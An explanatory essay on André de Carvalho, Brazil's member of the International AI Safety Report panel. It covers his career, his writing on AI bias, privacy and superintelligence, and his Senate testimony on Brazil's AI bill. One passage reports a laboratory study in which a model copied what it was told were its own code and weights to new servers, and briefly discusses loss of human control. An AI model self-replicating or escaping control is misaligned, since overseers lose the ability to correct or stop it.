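# André de Carvalho: Brazil's member of the International AI Safety Report panel and his views on AI risk and governance

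## His career and Brazil's seat on the report's advisory panel

André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho is a Brazilian computer scientist at the University of São Paulo (USP). His field is machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data. Since 2024 he has held Brazil's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the most capable AI systems and their risks.

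Carvalho was one of two Brazilians who worked on the first full edition of the report, and the one the Brazilian government chose. In Brazil, he has spoken and written about the dangers of AI and joined debates over how the country should regulate AI and fund research on it. His record is one example of how the international discussion of AI safety reaches a large country outside the United States and China.

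He earned a bachelor's degree (1987) and a master's in computer science (1990) at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, and a doctorate in electronic engineering (1994) at the University of Kent in England. These dates come from the career summary in USP's *André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho*, a translation of his entry in Lattes, the national database of academic CVs. He has been a full professor since 2006 and became director of USP's Institute of Mathematics and Computer Sciences (ICMC) in São Carlos in 2022. His author note in Carvalho, Medeiros and Meira (2026), *Promoção da evolução responsável de inteligência artificial e tecnologias correlatas*, an article on the responsible development of AI, still gave this as his current post in January 2026. His books include *A General Introduction to Data Analytics* (2018) and a 2011 textbook that approaches artificial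 intelligence through machine learning, which won a Jabuti, Brazil's best-known book prize.

De Carvalho directs IARA, a Brazilian centre for applied AI research, and coordinates a national institute on AI for social good. He served two terms as vice-president of the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC), from 2019 to 2023, and has sat on the committee that advises CNPq, the federal research council, on computer science. USP's summary lists his research areas as machine learning, data mining and data science, with applications in various fields. The list does not include AI safety in the narrower sense, the study of how advanced systems might cause severe harm and how to prevent it. His only direct connection to that subject in the summary is his place on the report's advisory panel. The closest other item is a seat on the strategy board of a British doctoral centre for accountable, responsible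 and transparent AI, at the University of Bath.

### The report and its editions

The report grew out of the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for politicians, companies and researchers. The countries there agreed to support a shared scientific assessment, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to chair it. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a permanent international home.

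The project was first called the "State of the Science Report". On 1 February 2024, the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* introduced the advisory panel and a new title, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. Carvalho's CV lists him on the "UK Expert Advisory Panel for the State of Science Report", which is the same panel under the older name.

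Three volumes have come out since. The first, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had 75 contributors and was ready in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued a short update on capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that October, and Bengio and colleagues added another on technical safeguards in November. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), in time for a summit in India.

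All of these deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The 2025 edition covers what such AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and so left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the earlier edition had covered. No edition recommends policies.

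### The evidence for his membership

The interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025 both list Carvalho and his institute beside Brazil. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated on 4 July 2025, still lists him as Brazil's panel member. The list had changed since the January edition, with new representatives for the United States and the OECD, and with Australia and the Philippines marked "awaiting nomination".

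The evidence for the 2026 edition is less direct, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the countries on the panel but not the people, and refers readers to a web page for the names. The report lists its 92 authors by role, with the writers first, then the Senior Advisers, then the government nominees in roughly alphabetical order. Carvalho is in the last group. His author note from January 2026 (Carvalho and colleagues) also describes him, in the present tense, as a member of the report's committee of experts.

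The seat did not end with the 2025 edition, though it could have. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the procedures for the first two volumes, provides for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, and some seats did change hands. Bronwyn Fox held Australia's seat in January 2025, but the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu as its member for the 2026 edition. The United States had a member in both earlier volumes but is not on the 2026 list of countries.

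Of the 32 panel members in the May 2024 volume, 25 were also among the authors in 2026, so little can be inferred from Brazil keeping de Carvalho. The February 2026 author list is the latest dated roster that names him.

### How he got the seat, and what the work was

After Bletchley, the British government asked each participating country to put forward an expert. Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) invited Carvalho because of his expertise, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). He also belongs to the governance group for the ministry's national AI strategy, and the ministry helps to fund IARA, as Agência FAPESP's *World experts create document on AI capabilities and risks* (2024) mentions. Such ties are not unusual for a government nominee. Other governments sent people much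 closer to power or business, including a Commerce Department official for the United States and a Sony executive for Japan.

Carvalho told Jornal da USP that the team began in 2024, met regularly and reviewed the drafts repeatedly, and that "each expert had to suggest adjustments, additions, and changes". In a second stage, he said, two more committees joined, one of senior experts to ensure technical accuracy and one of editors to handle the final wording. A more extensive review for coherence and clarity followed. The second stage must have begun early, since all three groups already appear in the interim report of May 2024.

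His account fits the UK government's formal procedures fairly well, except that they give the Chair, not a committee of editors, final authority over scope, the choice of writers and content, "including wording in the final version". Under these procedures, the panel meets at least twice during the making of each report, with the Chair presiding, and gives feedback on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides.

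So panel members can comment on the report but don't decide what goes in it. Their comments can matter early as well as late. In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for its later feedback on the full draft. The panel's stated role in the 2026 report is narrower. Bengio and colleagues write that it "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. The panel reviewed a consolidated draft alongside the Senior Advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers then incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate.

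After publication, members also have a duty to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government. When Carvalho explains the report to a Brazilian journalist, he is doing part of his job as a member, which is useful context for reading the resulting coverage.

### The other Brazilian

Teresa Ludermir, a professor of artificial intelligence at the Federal University of Pernambuco, where Carvalho took his first two degrees, has been a Senior Adviser to the report for all three volumes. Both roles involve commenting on drafts, but Ludermir does not represent Brazil in the report. The Chair appointed her, and under the procedures the Senior Advisers give direction and support to the writing group. Carvalho was nominated by Brazil's government and advises the Chair.

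Ludermir also sits on a separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 people, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ludermir is the only Brazilian among them. Carvalho is not a member, though a person can apparently serve on both panels, since Balaraman Ravindran of India does. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

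### Keeping his views apart from the report's

A report with Carvalho's name on it is not a statement of his own views, because he could comment on sentences but could not require or remove them. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so at least some of them put their names to passages they would have written differently. According to the disclaimer at the front of that edition, the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments behind it. For 2026 Bengio and colleagues softened this to "does not necessarily represent".

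Authorship also does not show where Carvalho influenced the report, because the volumes do not attribute changes to the panel members who asked for them. If the report rates a risk as serious, for example, he may have pressed for that judgement, argued against it, or said nothing about it.

Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their dissent printed, and Bengio included a section of "Differing views" in the interim report. Every entry comes from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, who found the report's tone too negative and wanted more on social effects and human rights. Carvalho's absence from the section is weak evidence that he had no grave objection to the draft as a whole, but it is no evidence of what he thought about particular findings. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such section, although the procedures also allowed dissent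 in footnotes.

The article in Jornal da USP is the fullest account of Carvalho's part in the report, and its author works in the communications office of the institute Carvalho directs. It is a good source for what he wanted to say, but less reliable for telling his views from the report's. It says that the report makes no policy recommendations, but later says that the report "proposes a balance when it comes to regulating AI" and goes straight on to Carvalho's own preference for flexible rules. The article also describes the report as free of any industry influence. Companies did not write it, but Bengio thanked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, among others, for reviewing the 2025 edition.

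An older article links to the wrong report. On 15 May 2024 Agência FAPESP, the news service of São Paulo state's research foundation, announced that Carvalho had joined the British advisory committee, and closed with a link to "the full report". The link leads to *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a UK government paper that participants received at Bletchley in November 2023. The panel did not exist until 2024, so Carvalho cannot have advised on that paper as a member. The mix-up is understandable, because the article also describes a committee under Bengio reviewing the 2023 paper. In the article, Carvalho singles out two passages from the paper, one on a technological revolution that will change how people live and work, and the other on risks that cross national borders. He presumably agreed with them, but the words are the British government's. His own remarks in the article concern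 the misuse of AI and the possible arrival of machines more intelligent than people.

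## What he says the risks of AI are

Carvalho's fullest statement of his own view is *Inteligência Artificial* (2021), subtitled "risks, benefits and responsible use", an essay in the USP journal *Estudos Avançados*. He submitted it in March 2021, before he was involved with the report and about twenty months before ChatGPT appeared. By AI he mostly means software that helps someone make a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, whether a patient has a disease, or which of two treatments to give.

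He treats AI much like any other powerful technology. Fire can warm people or hurt them, he writes, and biology can produce new medicines or new viruses, depending on how people use it. He also thinks the worry is very old, and retells a story from Plato's *Phaedrus* as an early case of unease about automation. In it, the god Thamus objects to writing because people who depend on texts will stop using their memories. Carvalho suggests that films with AI as the villain may have fed the modern worry.

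His remedy is "responsible AI", by which he means AI that is fair, transparent and respects privacy. Most of the risks he sees are failures to meet one of these standards.

### Bias, black boxes and "likes"

A machine learning algorithm looks for patterns in past examples and builds a model that reproduces them. Carvalho says the algorithm reinforces the patterns it finds, so if they are biased, the model will be too, even if nobody intended it. He mentions a tool for identifying criminals that used racial information and so rated people of one race as more likely to be criminals.

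Carvalho explains why deleting race from the data, along with other "sensitive variables" such as religion, age and sexual orientation, may not stop a model from using them. If the data include income, and racial groups have different incomes, the model still uses race indirectly.

He doesn't develop the example further, but some invented numbers make it clearer. Suppose a bank has equally many applicants from two racial groups, and 80% of one group but only 40% of the other earn more than some threshold. The bank deletes race from its data, and its model learns to approve everyone above the threshold. It then approves the richer group at twice the rate of the poorer one. Three quarters of the people it refuses come from the poorer group, although the model was never given anyone's race.

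It is harder to say whether this bank is doing anything wrong. Income affects whether someone can repay a loan, so the gap might reflect prejudice, unequal incomes, or both. Bengio discusses this difficulty in the report's 2025 edition. Researchers don't have a clear way to separate data that reflect genuine differences between groups from data that perpetuate bias, and some mathematical results indicate that no system can meet every definition of fairness at once. Carvalho does not say which definition he would choose.

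To find out whether a model is prejudiced, he suggests using algorithms that produce transparent models. He sorts models into three types:

- **Black-box:** nobody can interpret how the model reaches its decisions.
- **Grey-box:** people can interpret it in part.
- **White-box:** anyone can understand how it decides.

If the bank's model were a white box, a refused applicant could see that income was the deciding factor, and a critic could ask whether it should have been.

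Carvalho writes that the more transparent a model is, the more people trust its decisions. He adds that transparency lets people check those decisions, which seems to me the stronger argument for it.

Someone who can see how a model works may find that it works badly, and should then trust it less. People can also trust AI too much. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes.

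He also mentions explainable AI, which is research into interpreting black-box models. This research matters more now than in 2021 because, as Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition, the language models behind chatbots are largely inscrutable even to their developers.

Carvalho starts his discussion of privacy with people's control over how their data is collected, used and shared. His example is a 2015 study by Youyou and colleagues, who applied machine learning only to the "likes" that volunteers had given on a social network. He reports that with ten likes, the models "knew" a person better than a work colleague did. They needed 150 likes to do better than a family member and 300 to do better than a spouse. The study's title makes the narrower claim that computers judge personalities better than humans do.

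This is a good example partly because no data was leaked or stolen. The volunteers gave their likes freely, and the models inferred the sensitive information from them. Only control over how the likes were used, rather than over their collection and sharing, would have prevented that, and few people can foresee every use of what they click on. Carvalho adds that the same kind of analysis can do good, for instance by reducing harassment on social networks.

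### Machines more intelligent than people

Carvalho gives less space to a very different danger. He quotes at length from a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, which he dates to 1966 (others give 1965). Good's argument runs as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
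3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Carvalho neither disputes nor endorses this. In *Inteligência Artificial* he never says whether such a machine is possible, whether the improvements would continue, or when this might happen. He attributes to Good the view that the risks are real and urgent and deserve discussion outside science fiction. He also uses the same paper to illustrate a possible benefit, citing Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much to the British economy as John Maynard Keynes was.

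De Carvalho writes that one of the main uncertainties is how to deal with conflicts between machines and people. He adds that slow biochemical processes guide human beings, while machines are becoming tougher and more efficient, but he does not conclude that the machines would win.

The comparison probably comes from *Living with artificial intelligence* (2018), by the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold, which he cites a little earlier. They wrote that human brains run at "slow biochemical processing speeds", and that machines could therefore far surpass them. Their main concerns were how to give such machines goals that match human values, and how much freedom people would lose if that succeeded. Carvalho mentions the balance between safety and autonomy but doesn't discuss the problem of goals.

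This leaves a gap in his conclusion. He writes that avoiding the risks people fear is inseparable from responsible use, meaning fairness, transparency and privacy. Those principles are a reasonable answer to a biased loan model. Transparency might help people see what Good's machine was doing, but they would still need a way to stop it.

In *Entrevista com André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho* (2023), an interview in Revista da CGU, the journal of Brazil's federal comptroller, he said that ethical AI should protect privacy, avoid prejudice, be sustainable and be *segura*, which can mean "safe" or "secure". He did not mention machines more intelligent than people.

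By May 2024, when he had joined the advisory panel, such machines had become part of his own case for urgency, which in 2021 he had left to Good. According to Agência FAPESP, he said that the science-fiction scenario had already arrived, and that nobody could yet predict the consequences of misuse and the emergence of AI more intelligent than humans. The article then quotes him directly: "That's why it's so urgent to discuss and produce documents like this". The remark about prediction is the reporter's paraphrase, and it could mean either that nobody knows what such an AI would do or that nobody knows whether it will come. On either reading, he was expressing uncertainty, not making a forecast.

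### The weak link

In March 2025 Carvalho compared AI to a biological virus. If one country fails to take effective precautions, he told Jornal da USP, the threat can spread quickly around the world. Unless countries coordinate their policies, he said, one "weak link in the chain" can put everyone at risk. He did not spell out the steps in between, but the argument seems to need these:

1. Some harms from AI can begin in one country and reach people in others.
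2. A country cannot keep them out just by regulating what happens on its own territory.
3. Countries differ in how careful they are, and the harm can start wherever precautions are weakest.
4. So each country's safety depends partly on the least careful one, and countries have reason to agree on common precautions.

His description fits some harms well. An attacker can break into a hospital's computers from another continent. A biological weapon made with AI's help could spread the way he describes. The strongest example may be open-weight models, which anyone can download. As Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and its safeguards are easier to remove. One country's decision to allow a release therefore affects all the others.

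An AI system that escaped human control and copied itself onto computers abroad would fit the comparison too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, although in at least one laboratory study a model had copied to new servers what it was told were its own code and weights.

A biased credit model at a foreign bank harms that bank's applicants but leaves Brazilian applicants no worse off, and Brazil can deal with its own banks without waiting for other countries. Bias does sometimes cross borders inside a product. Bengio gives the example of a model meant to support expecting mothers in rural Malawi, which won't work properly if its developers trained it on data from urban Canada. But buyers can test a product and refuse it, unlike people exposed to a virus. Privacy falls in between, because a foreign company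 can hold Brazilians' data, but Brazilian law can still apply to a company that does business in Brazil.

The comparison has limits even for the harms that do spread. Countries can partly protect themselves, for example by securing critical infrastructure, just as vaccination protects a population whose neighbours have no vaccine. A new virus can appear almost anywhere, but only a few countries develop the most capable AI. An agreement among those few would address much of the danger at its source, though not the misuse of models already in circulation. But if one country with weak safeguards really did undermine everyone's safety, even a global policy would fail if a single country stayed out. Carvalho's argument is a good reason to coordinate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the release of dangerous models, but a much weaker reason to coordinate on fairness, the subject he explained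 most carefully in 2021.

### His concerns and the report's

The same article in Jornal da USP lists the report's "three main concerns" as malicious people using AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, and autonomous weapons that make decisions without human intervention. The list is the writer's summary, with no quotation from Carvalho, and is only partly right.

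The 2025 edition has sections on cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion, and biological and chemical attacks, but not on autonomous weapons. In the introduction, Bengio mentions lethal autonomous weapons as a military use of narrow AI, meaning AI built for a specific task, and places them outside the report's scope. The writer may have had in mind the report's discussion of AI agents, which act with little human oversight, or of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, though the article never uses the term "loss of control". The list is therefore not good evidence that Carvalho ranks autonomous weapons among the top dangers.

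His January 2026 article with Claudia Bauzer Medeiros and Wagner Meira Jr., both computer scientists, is a better guide, though it does not attribute opinions to individual authors. Carvalho and colleagues call for greater "control and predictability" in large language models. They mean that models should produce results closer to what people expect and specify, such as answers with guarantees of truthfulness. This is a more modest concern than loss of control, despite the similar wording. The 2026 edition of the report covers fabricated answers under "reliability challenges", separately from loss of control.

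They also set out five ethical principles, citing UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI:

- beneficence, which includes well-being, dignity and sustainability
- non-maleficence, which includes privacy and technical reliability
- justice, which includes non-discrimination and solidarity
- autonomy, the freedom and power to decide
- transparency, which includes accountability, trust and explainability

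The paper keeps all three parts of Carvalho's 2021 definition of responsible AI and adds reliability, sustainability and autonomy. It says that turning such abstract principles into working mechanisms is hard, especially when contexts, cultures and laws differ, even within one institution. It calls for tools that build ethics in from the design stage, sound foundations for regulation, and training for professionals. It also calls for metrics, acceptable thresholds and a way to verify and accredit systems, but does not propose specific thresholds.

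A month after Carvalho's article appeared, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and the environment but kept loss of control. Bengio and colleagues wanted to concentrate on the questions that scientists understand least and to complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel; they did not dismiss the dropped subjects as minor. But the edition leaves out much of what Carvalho has written about most. Many of his examples from 2021, such as models for loans and diagnoses, would often count as narrow AI, which was never the report's main subject. In 2026 he and his co-authors were still reminding readers that AI is much broader than language models.

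Human autonomy is one concern they still share. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. This resembles Thamus's fear, in Plato's Phaedrus, that writing would weaken people's memory.

Another risk is loss of control, and in the 2025 edition Bengio names Good, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener among the pioneers who worried about it. He distinguishes whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control from whether they would use that ability. Good's argument about machines designing better machines bears mainly on the first question. Experts disagree about the overall risk. Some consider it implausible, some likely, and some modest but worth attention because the harm could be so severe.

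Carvalho does not say in any of these essays, articles and interviews which of those positions he holds. He gives no probability of human extinction and no date by which machines might surpass people. He does not mention signing an open letter on AI risk, though he may have signed one, since the best-known letters have thousands of signatories.

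## How he would regulate AI: the 2023 Senate hearing and Brazil's AI bill

Carvalho has said more about regulation than about the odds of catastrophe. He wants rules that prevent abuse while leaving Brazil room to develop its own AI. His most direct contribution to lawmaking was a short talk to a Senate committee on 19 October 2023.

The committee was examining Bill 2338, a proposed general law on AI based on the work of a commission of jurists. Eight invited speakers had up to ten minutes each. Carvalho spoke by video for the Brazilian Computer Society, in place of its president, Thais Vasconcelos Batista. The official transcript, Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), also contains a speech by a different Carvalho, Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the national data protection authority (ANPD).

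### What he told the senators

He began by saying he would discuss another side of the regulation debate, the opportunities that Brazil should take care not to inhibit. He then spent nearly the whole talk on slides about Brazil's place in AI.

The world market for AI, according to one estimate he cited, will reach $2.5 trillion in 2032. Latin America and the Middle East had the smallest shares in 2022, together 14.26%. The rest of his figures were mostly rankings:

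| What the slide measured | Where Brazil stood |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI, by country | Not on the chart, which the United States, China and the UK led |
| Private investment in AI | Not on the chart, though Argentina was, for 2022 |
| People trained in AI | Slightly below the Netherlands, which has under a tenth of Brazil's population |
| Top specialists as a share of all AI specialists | 6.5%, against 18.1% in the United States and 5.4% in China |
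| Universities with the most top AI specialists, 2017 | University of São Paulo in fifth place |
| Scientific publications on AI | Well behind Canada, slightly ahead of South Korea |
| A global AI index, overall | 35th |
| The same index, talent only | 21st |

Some of these figures look rather good for Brazil, but Carvalho warned against taking comfort in them. He said Brazil's 6.5% is higher than China's 5.4% only because Brazil has so few specialists to begin with. His own university's fifth place came from about 60 people, and he cautioned that "one swallow doesn't make a summer". Other countries were hiring away new graduates and even professors, and he feared Brazil would lose the critical mass it needs to matter in the field.

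He concluded that Brazil needs regulation that prevents abuses, but should also use the occasion to create opportunities. He said the country has some talented people, startups and research centres, but not many, and the centres have few resources. Unless that changed, he said, Brazil would have "an excellent regulation of AI" but no strong AI and no international role.

The figures show that Brazil is behind and suggest that it is better at producing talented people than at whatever else the index measures, but they don't show that regulation would hold it back. Brazil fell behind during years when it had no general AI law. One component of the index, "operating environment", might have been relevant to regulation, but Carvalho did not give Brazil's score on it. In his 2021 essay *Inteligência Artificial*, he had written that the countries seeking to lead in AI both invest heavily and create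 rules to prevent abuse. On that account, regulation is part of what leading countries do, and Brazil lacked the investment.

The speech is best read as a warning to the senators not to mistake an AI law for an AI policy. He did not ask them to drop or delay the bill, and he named no article that he wanted them to change.

Nobody asked Carvalho a question. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur (the member who drafts the committee's version), called the talk impressive on the need for investment and for training specialists. He then said Brazil would need a "living law" that could regulate without impeding. This is close to Carvalho's position, but Gomes credited the idea to earlier conversations with jurists, legislators and others, so it is not evidence that Carvalho persuaded him.

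### What the other speakers wanted

Two speakers rejected the idea that regulation threatens innovation. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who directs a research institute, called it disinformation to say that the bill could paralyse scientific and technological development. André Lucas Fernandes, a lawyer who runs a technology policy institute in Recife, argued that a legal vacuum is worse for innovators than a law, because a law gives them stability and predictability. Parts of Brazilian industry seem to share his concern about the legal vacuum. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complained at the start of its study of the bill that the lack of a specific framework creates uncertainty.

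Carvalho, who spoke before Fernandes, did not claim that the bill would paralyse anything, and the two differed mainly over what Congress should spend its time on. Fernandes wanted legislators to concentrate on systems that rank people, refuse them credit or watch them in public, and to leave promoting AI to the executive. Yet he found the bill timid on innovation, since it offered little beyond "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The view closest to Carvalho's came from Diogo Cortiz of the Catholic University of São Paulo, who distinguished regulation *of* AI from regulation *for* AI and said that the national AI strategy had no budget and no well-defined targets.

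Borges de Carvalho, from the data protection authority, also asked for a balance between fundamental rights and innovation. But he said far more than Carvalho about how to strike it, and he discussed enforcement, which Carvalho did not. Many of the uses the bill treated as high-risk, such as hiring, border control and health, involve personal data, so Brazil's data protection law already applies to them. He wanted Congress to make the two laws consistent and to give his agency the central role in enforcement and the means to carry it out.

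Marcelo Finger, a computer scientist at Carvalho's university, argued that bans are futile. Italy had banned ChatGPT, he said, and the ban was a tremendous failure that the Italians soon reversed. (This is a little unfair to the Italians. Their data protection authority lifted the block after OpenAI had made changes to its privacy practices.) He preferred the deal that had just ended the Hollywood writers' strike:

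- Studios may hand writers a draft made by AI, but must pay them as if they had written it themselves.
- Writers may use AI tools in their own work, with some restrictions.
- Studios may not feed old scripts into an AI system to generate new ones.

Finger thought this worked because copyright law already gave both sides something to bargain over. A script written entirely by AI gets no copyright, so the studios needed human writers. Actors had no equally clear law covering their faces and voices, and their dispute was harder to settle. His example also helps Carvalho's case, because a clear rule made the technology easier to adopt.

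### The bill and its slow progress

Bill 2338 sorts AI systems by risk, which depends on their impact on human life and fundamental rights, and each level has its own rules, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) explains. In outline:

- **Excessive risk:** the bill forbids these uses altogether.
- **High risk:** developers and users of the system must assess its effects on people's rights, keep records and provide for human oversight. The people it affects can ask for an explanation and contest the result.
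- **Everything else:** lighter duties apply, mainly of transparency.

The bill also deals with civil liability, codes of good practice and the reporting of serious incidents.

After almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, the Senate committee approved the AI bill without a roll call. The full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. It went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

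The Chamber set up a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. It held twelve meetings between May and September 2025, eleven of them with outside speakers. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) reports that companies and business groups made up 33.1% of the participants, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. Carvalho is not on its list of participants. Cleber Zanchettin represented the Brazilian Computer Society this time, and several other people from the University of São Paulo took part. Carvalho could have spoken at the regional seminars that began that October, which the count does not cover.

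The speakers disagreed about whether Brazil needs a new regulator or should strengthen the agencies it has, and about whether AI companies should pay authors for training on their work or only for commercial use of the results. They also disagreed about whether small towns and startups should face the same rules as large companies and federal agencies.

Rodrigues and colleagues expected the committee's final report in December 2025. It was still unfinished on 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) that Motta also wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate before a vote, because a bill that the Chamber amends has to go back there. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that by July the vote had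 been postponed until after the October elections.

On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It had apparently not come to a vote by early December. A separate bill on regulating "big tech", which the Chamber passed that month, is meant to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026).

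Carvalho's testimony came fourteen months before the Senate's vote, so it does not tell us what he thinks of the text that passed.

### Should the law regulate AI or its uses?

In the 2021 essay, Carvalho took up a proposal by Oren Etzioni, an American AI researcher, to regulate applications of AI instead of AI itself. Etzioni put forward five rules, including that an AI system must obey the laws that apply to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and must not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's permission.

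The best argument for this approach at the Senate hearing came from Gustavo Zaniboni, who spoke for a data governance association. Facial recognition can unlock a phone, help the police find a suspect, or let a government monitor everyone in a public square. Zaniboni said the first use carries no risk and the last carries extreme risk, but a law that declares biometrics high-risk treats all three alike.

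He also asked the senators to imagine three programs that screen job applicants. The first searches CVs for keywords and uses no AI. The second uses AI to interpret the CV but calculates the score with a fixed formula. In the third, a trained model decides, and its programmer doesn't quite know how. The applicant faces the same rejection in each case, but a law about AI might not cover the keyword search, even if it is the crudest method.

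General-purpose AI makes the approach harder to apply. A hospital, a school and a bank may all build products on the same language model. If the model invents facts, all three products have the same fault. Rules for applications would make each institution test for a problem that only the model's developer can fix. Etzioni's rule about operators also becomes unclear, since the operator could be the doctor, the hospital or the company that trained the model. And when someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, there is no application to regulate other than the chatbot itself.

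Rodrigues and colleagues record a proposal from the Chamber's hearings to have one set of rules for the underlying model, which speakers compared to an engine, and another for the system that someone builds with it, which they compared to a car.

A defender of Carvalho's view can reply that the danger still depends mostly on the use. For example, Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society told the senators that a mistake about the nutritional content of a plate of food is much less serious than a mistake about whether a patient has an eye disease that leads to blindness. The same model could make both mistakes. Strict rules for the medical use would also put pressure on the developer, because hospitals would refuse to buy a model without evidence that it works.

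This reply is partly right, but it relies on the buyer's bargaining power. A large hospital network might get test results from an American AI company, but a clinic in the interior of Pernambuco probably would not. So some duties for developers of general-purpose models seem necessary, in addition to rules on how AI is used.

Carvalho could probably accept that, though this is an inference. The loan and diagnosis models he had in mind in 2021 usually served one purpose, so a rule for the application also covered the model. His later comparison of AI to a virus suggests that some precautions have to come before a model's release, when nobody yet knows all its uses.

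### Can a flexible law be clear?

In March 2025 Carvalho told Jornal da USP that he favoured a flexible model of regulation, because laws on a fast-moving technology go out of date quickly. Congress has been working on Bill 2338 for more than three years, long enough that any detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would already look old.

But flexible rules can easily become vague. If a company cannot tell whether its product is high-risk, it doesn't know what it has to do, and a person harmed by the product doesn't know what to demand. Some participants in the Chamber's hearings complained that the definition of "excessive risk" created legal uncertainty. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that a law meant to provide predictability could create uncertainty instead. This is a particular difficulty for Carvalho, who asked for clear and lasting law in his 2021 essay.

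The two demands are compatible if they apply to different parts of the law. Congress could set the parts that should last, such as people's rights, who pays for damage and the penalties. A regulator could revise the list of high-risk uses and the technical standards as the technology changes. Fernandes described the bill's risk levels in roughly this way, as a graduated mechanism that can be updated. Zaniboni pointed to aviation, where every type of aircraft is different but all manufacturers must follow a rigorous, documented process. When a plane crashes, investigators find out what went wrong and the authorities improve the process.

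This division is a reconstruction of what Carvalho might say, since he has not set it out himself. It also has a drawback, because companies would be subject to rules that an agency can change, and much would depend on how good the agency is. Borges de Carvalho had asked the senators to strengthen his agency. A regulator needs specialists who understand AI to keep up with it, and Carvalho told the Senate that Brazil has too few of them and that they often leave.

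## Brazil's AI plan and the case for spending on research and training

Carvalho worries about the shortage of specialists partly because he thinks a country that cannot build AI will have to buy it. In *Inteligência Artificial* he wrote that Brazil's efforts to produce competitive AI were isolated and timid, with no clear strategy, and that the country was settling for a future as a consumer.

He expected this to leave Brazil paying royalties to foreign owners without getting every function of the tools it paid for. He also cited a 2018 McKinsey forecast that AI would raise economic benefits by up to 25% in the leading countries and by about 10% elsewhere. On that forecast, a country that buys its AI would still gain but would fall further behind the leaders.

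Opening research centres does not solve the problem by itself. He wrote that some Brazilian centres, which he did not name, are only showcases that help a company sell its products or reduce its taxes. In his view, a centre contributes to the country only if its research is as good as that of the main centres abroad.

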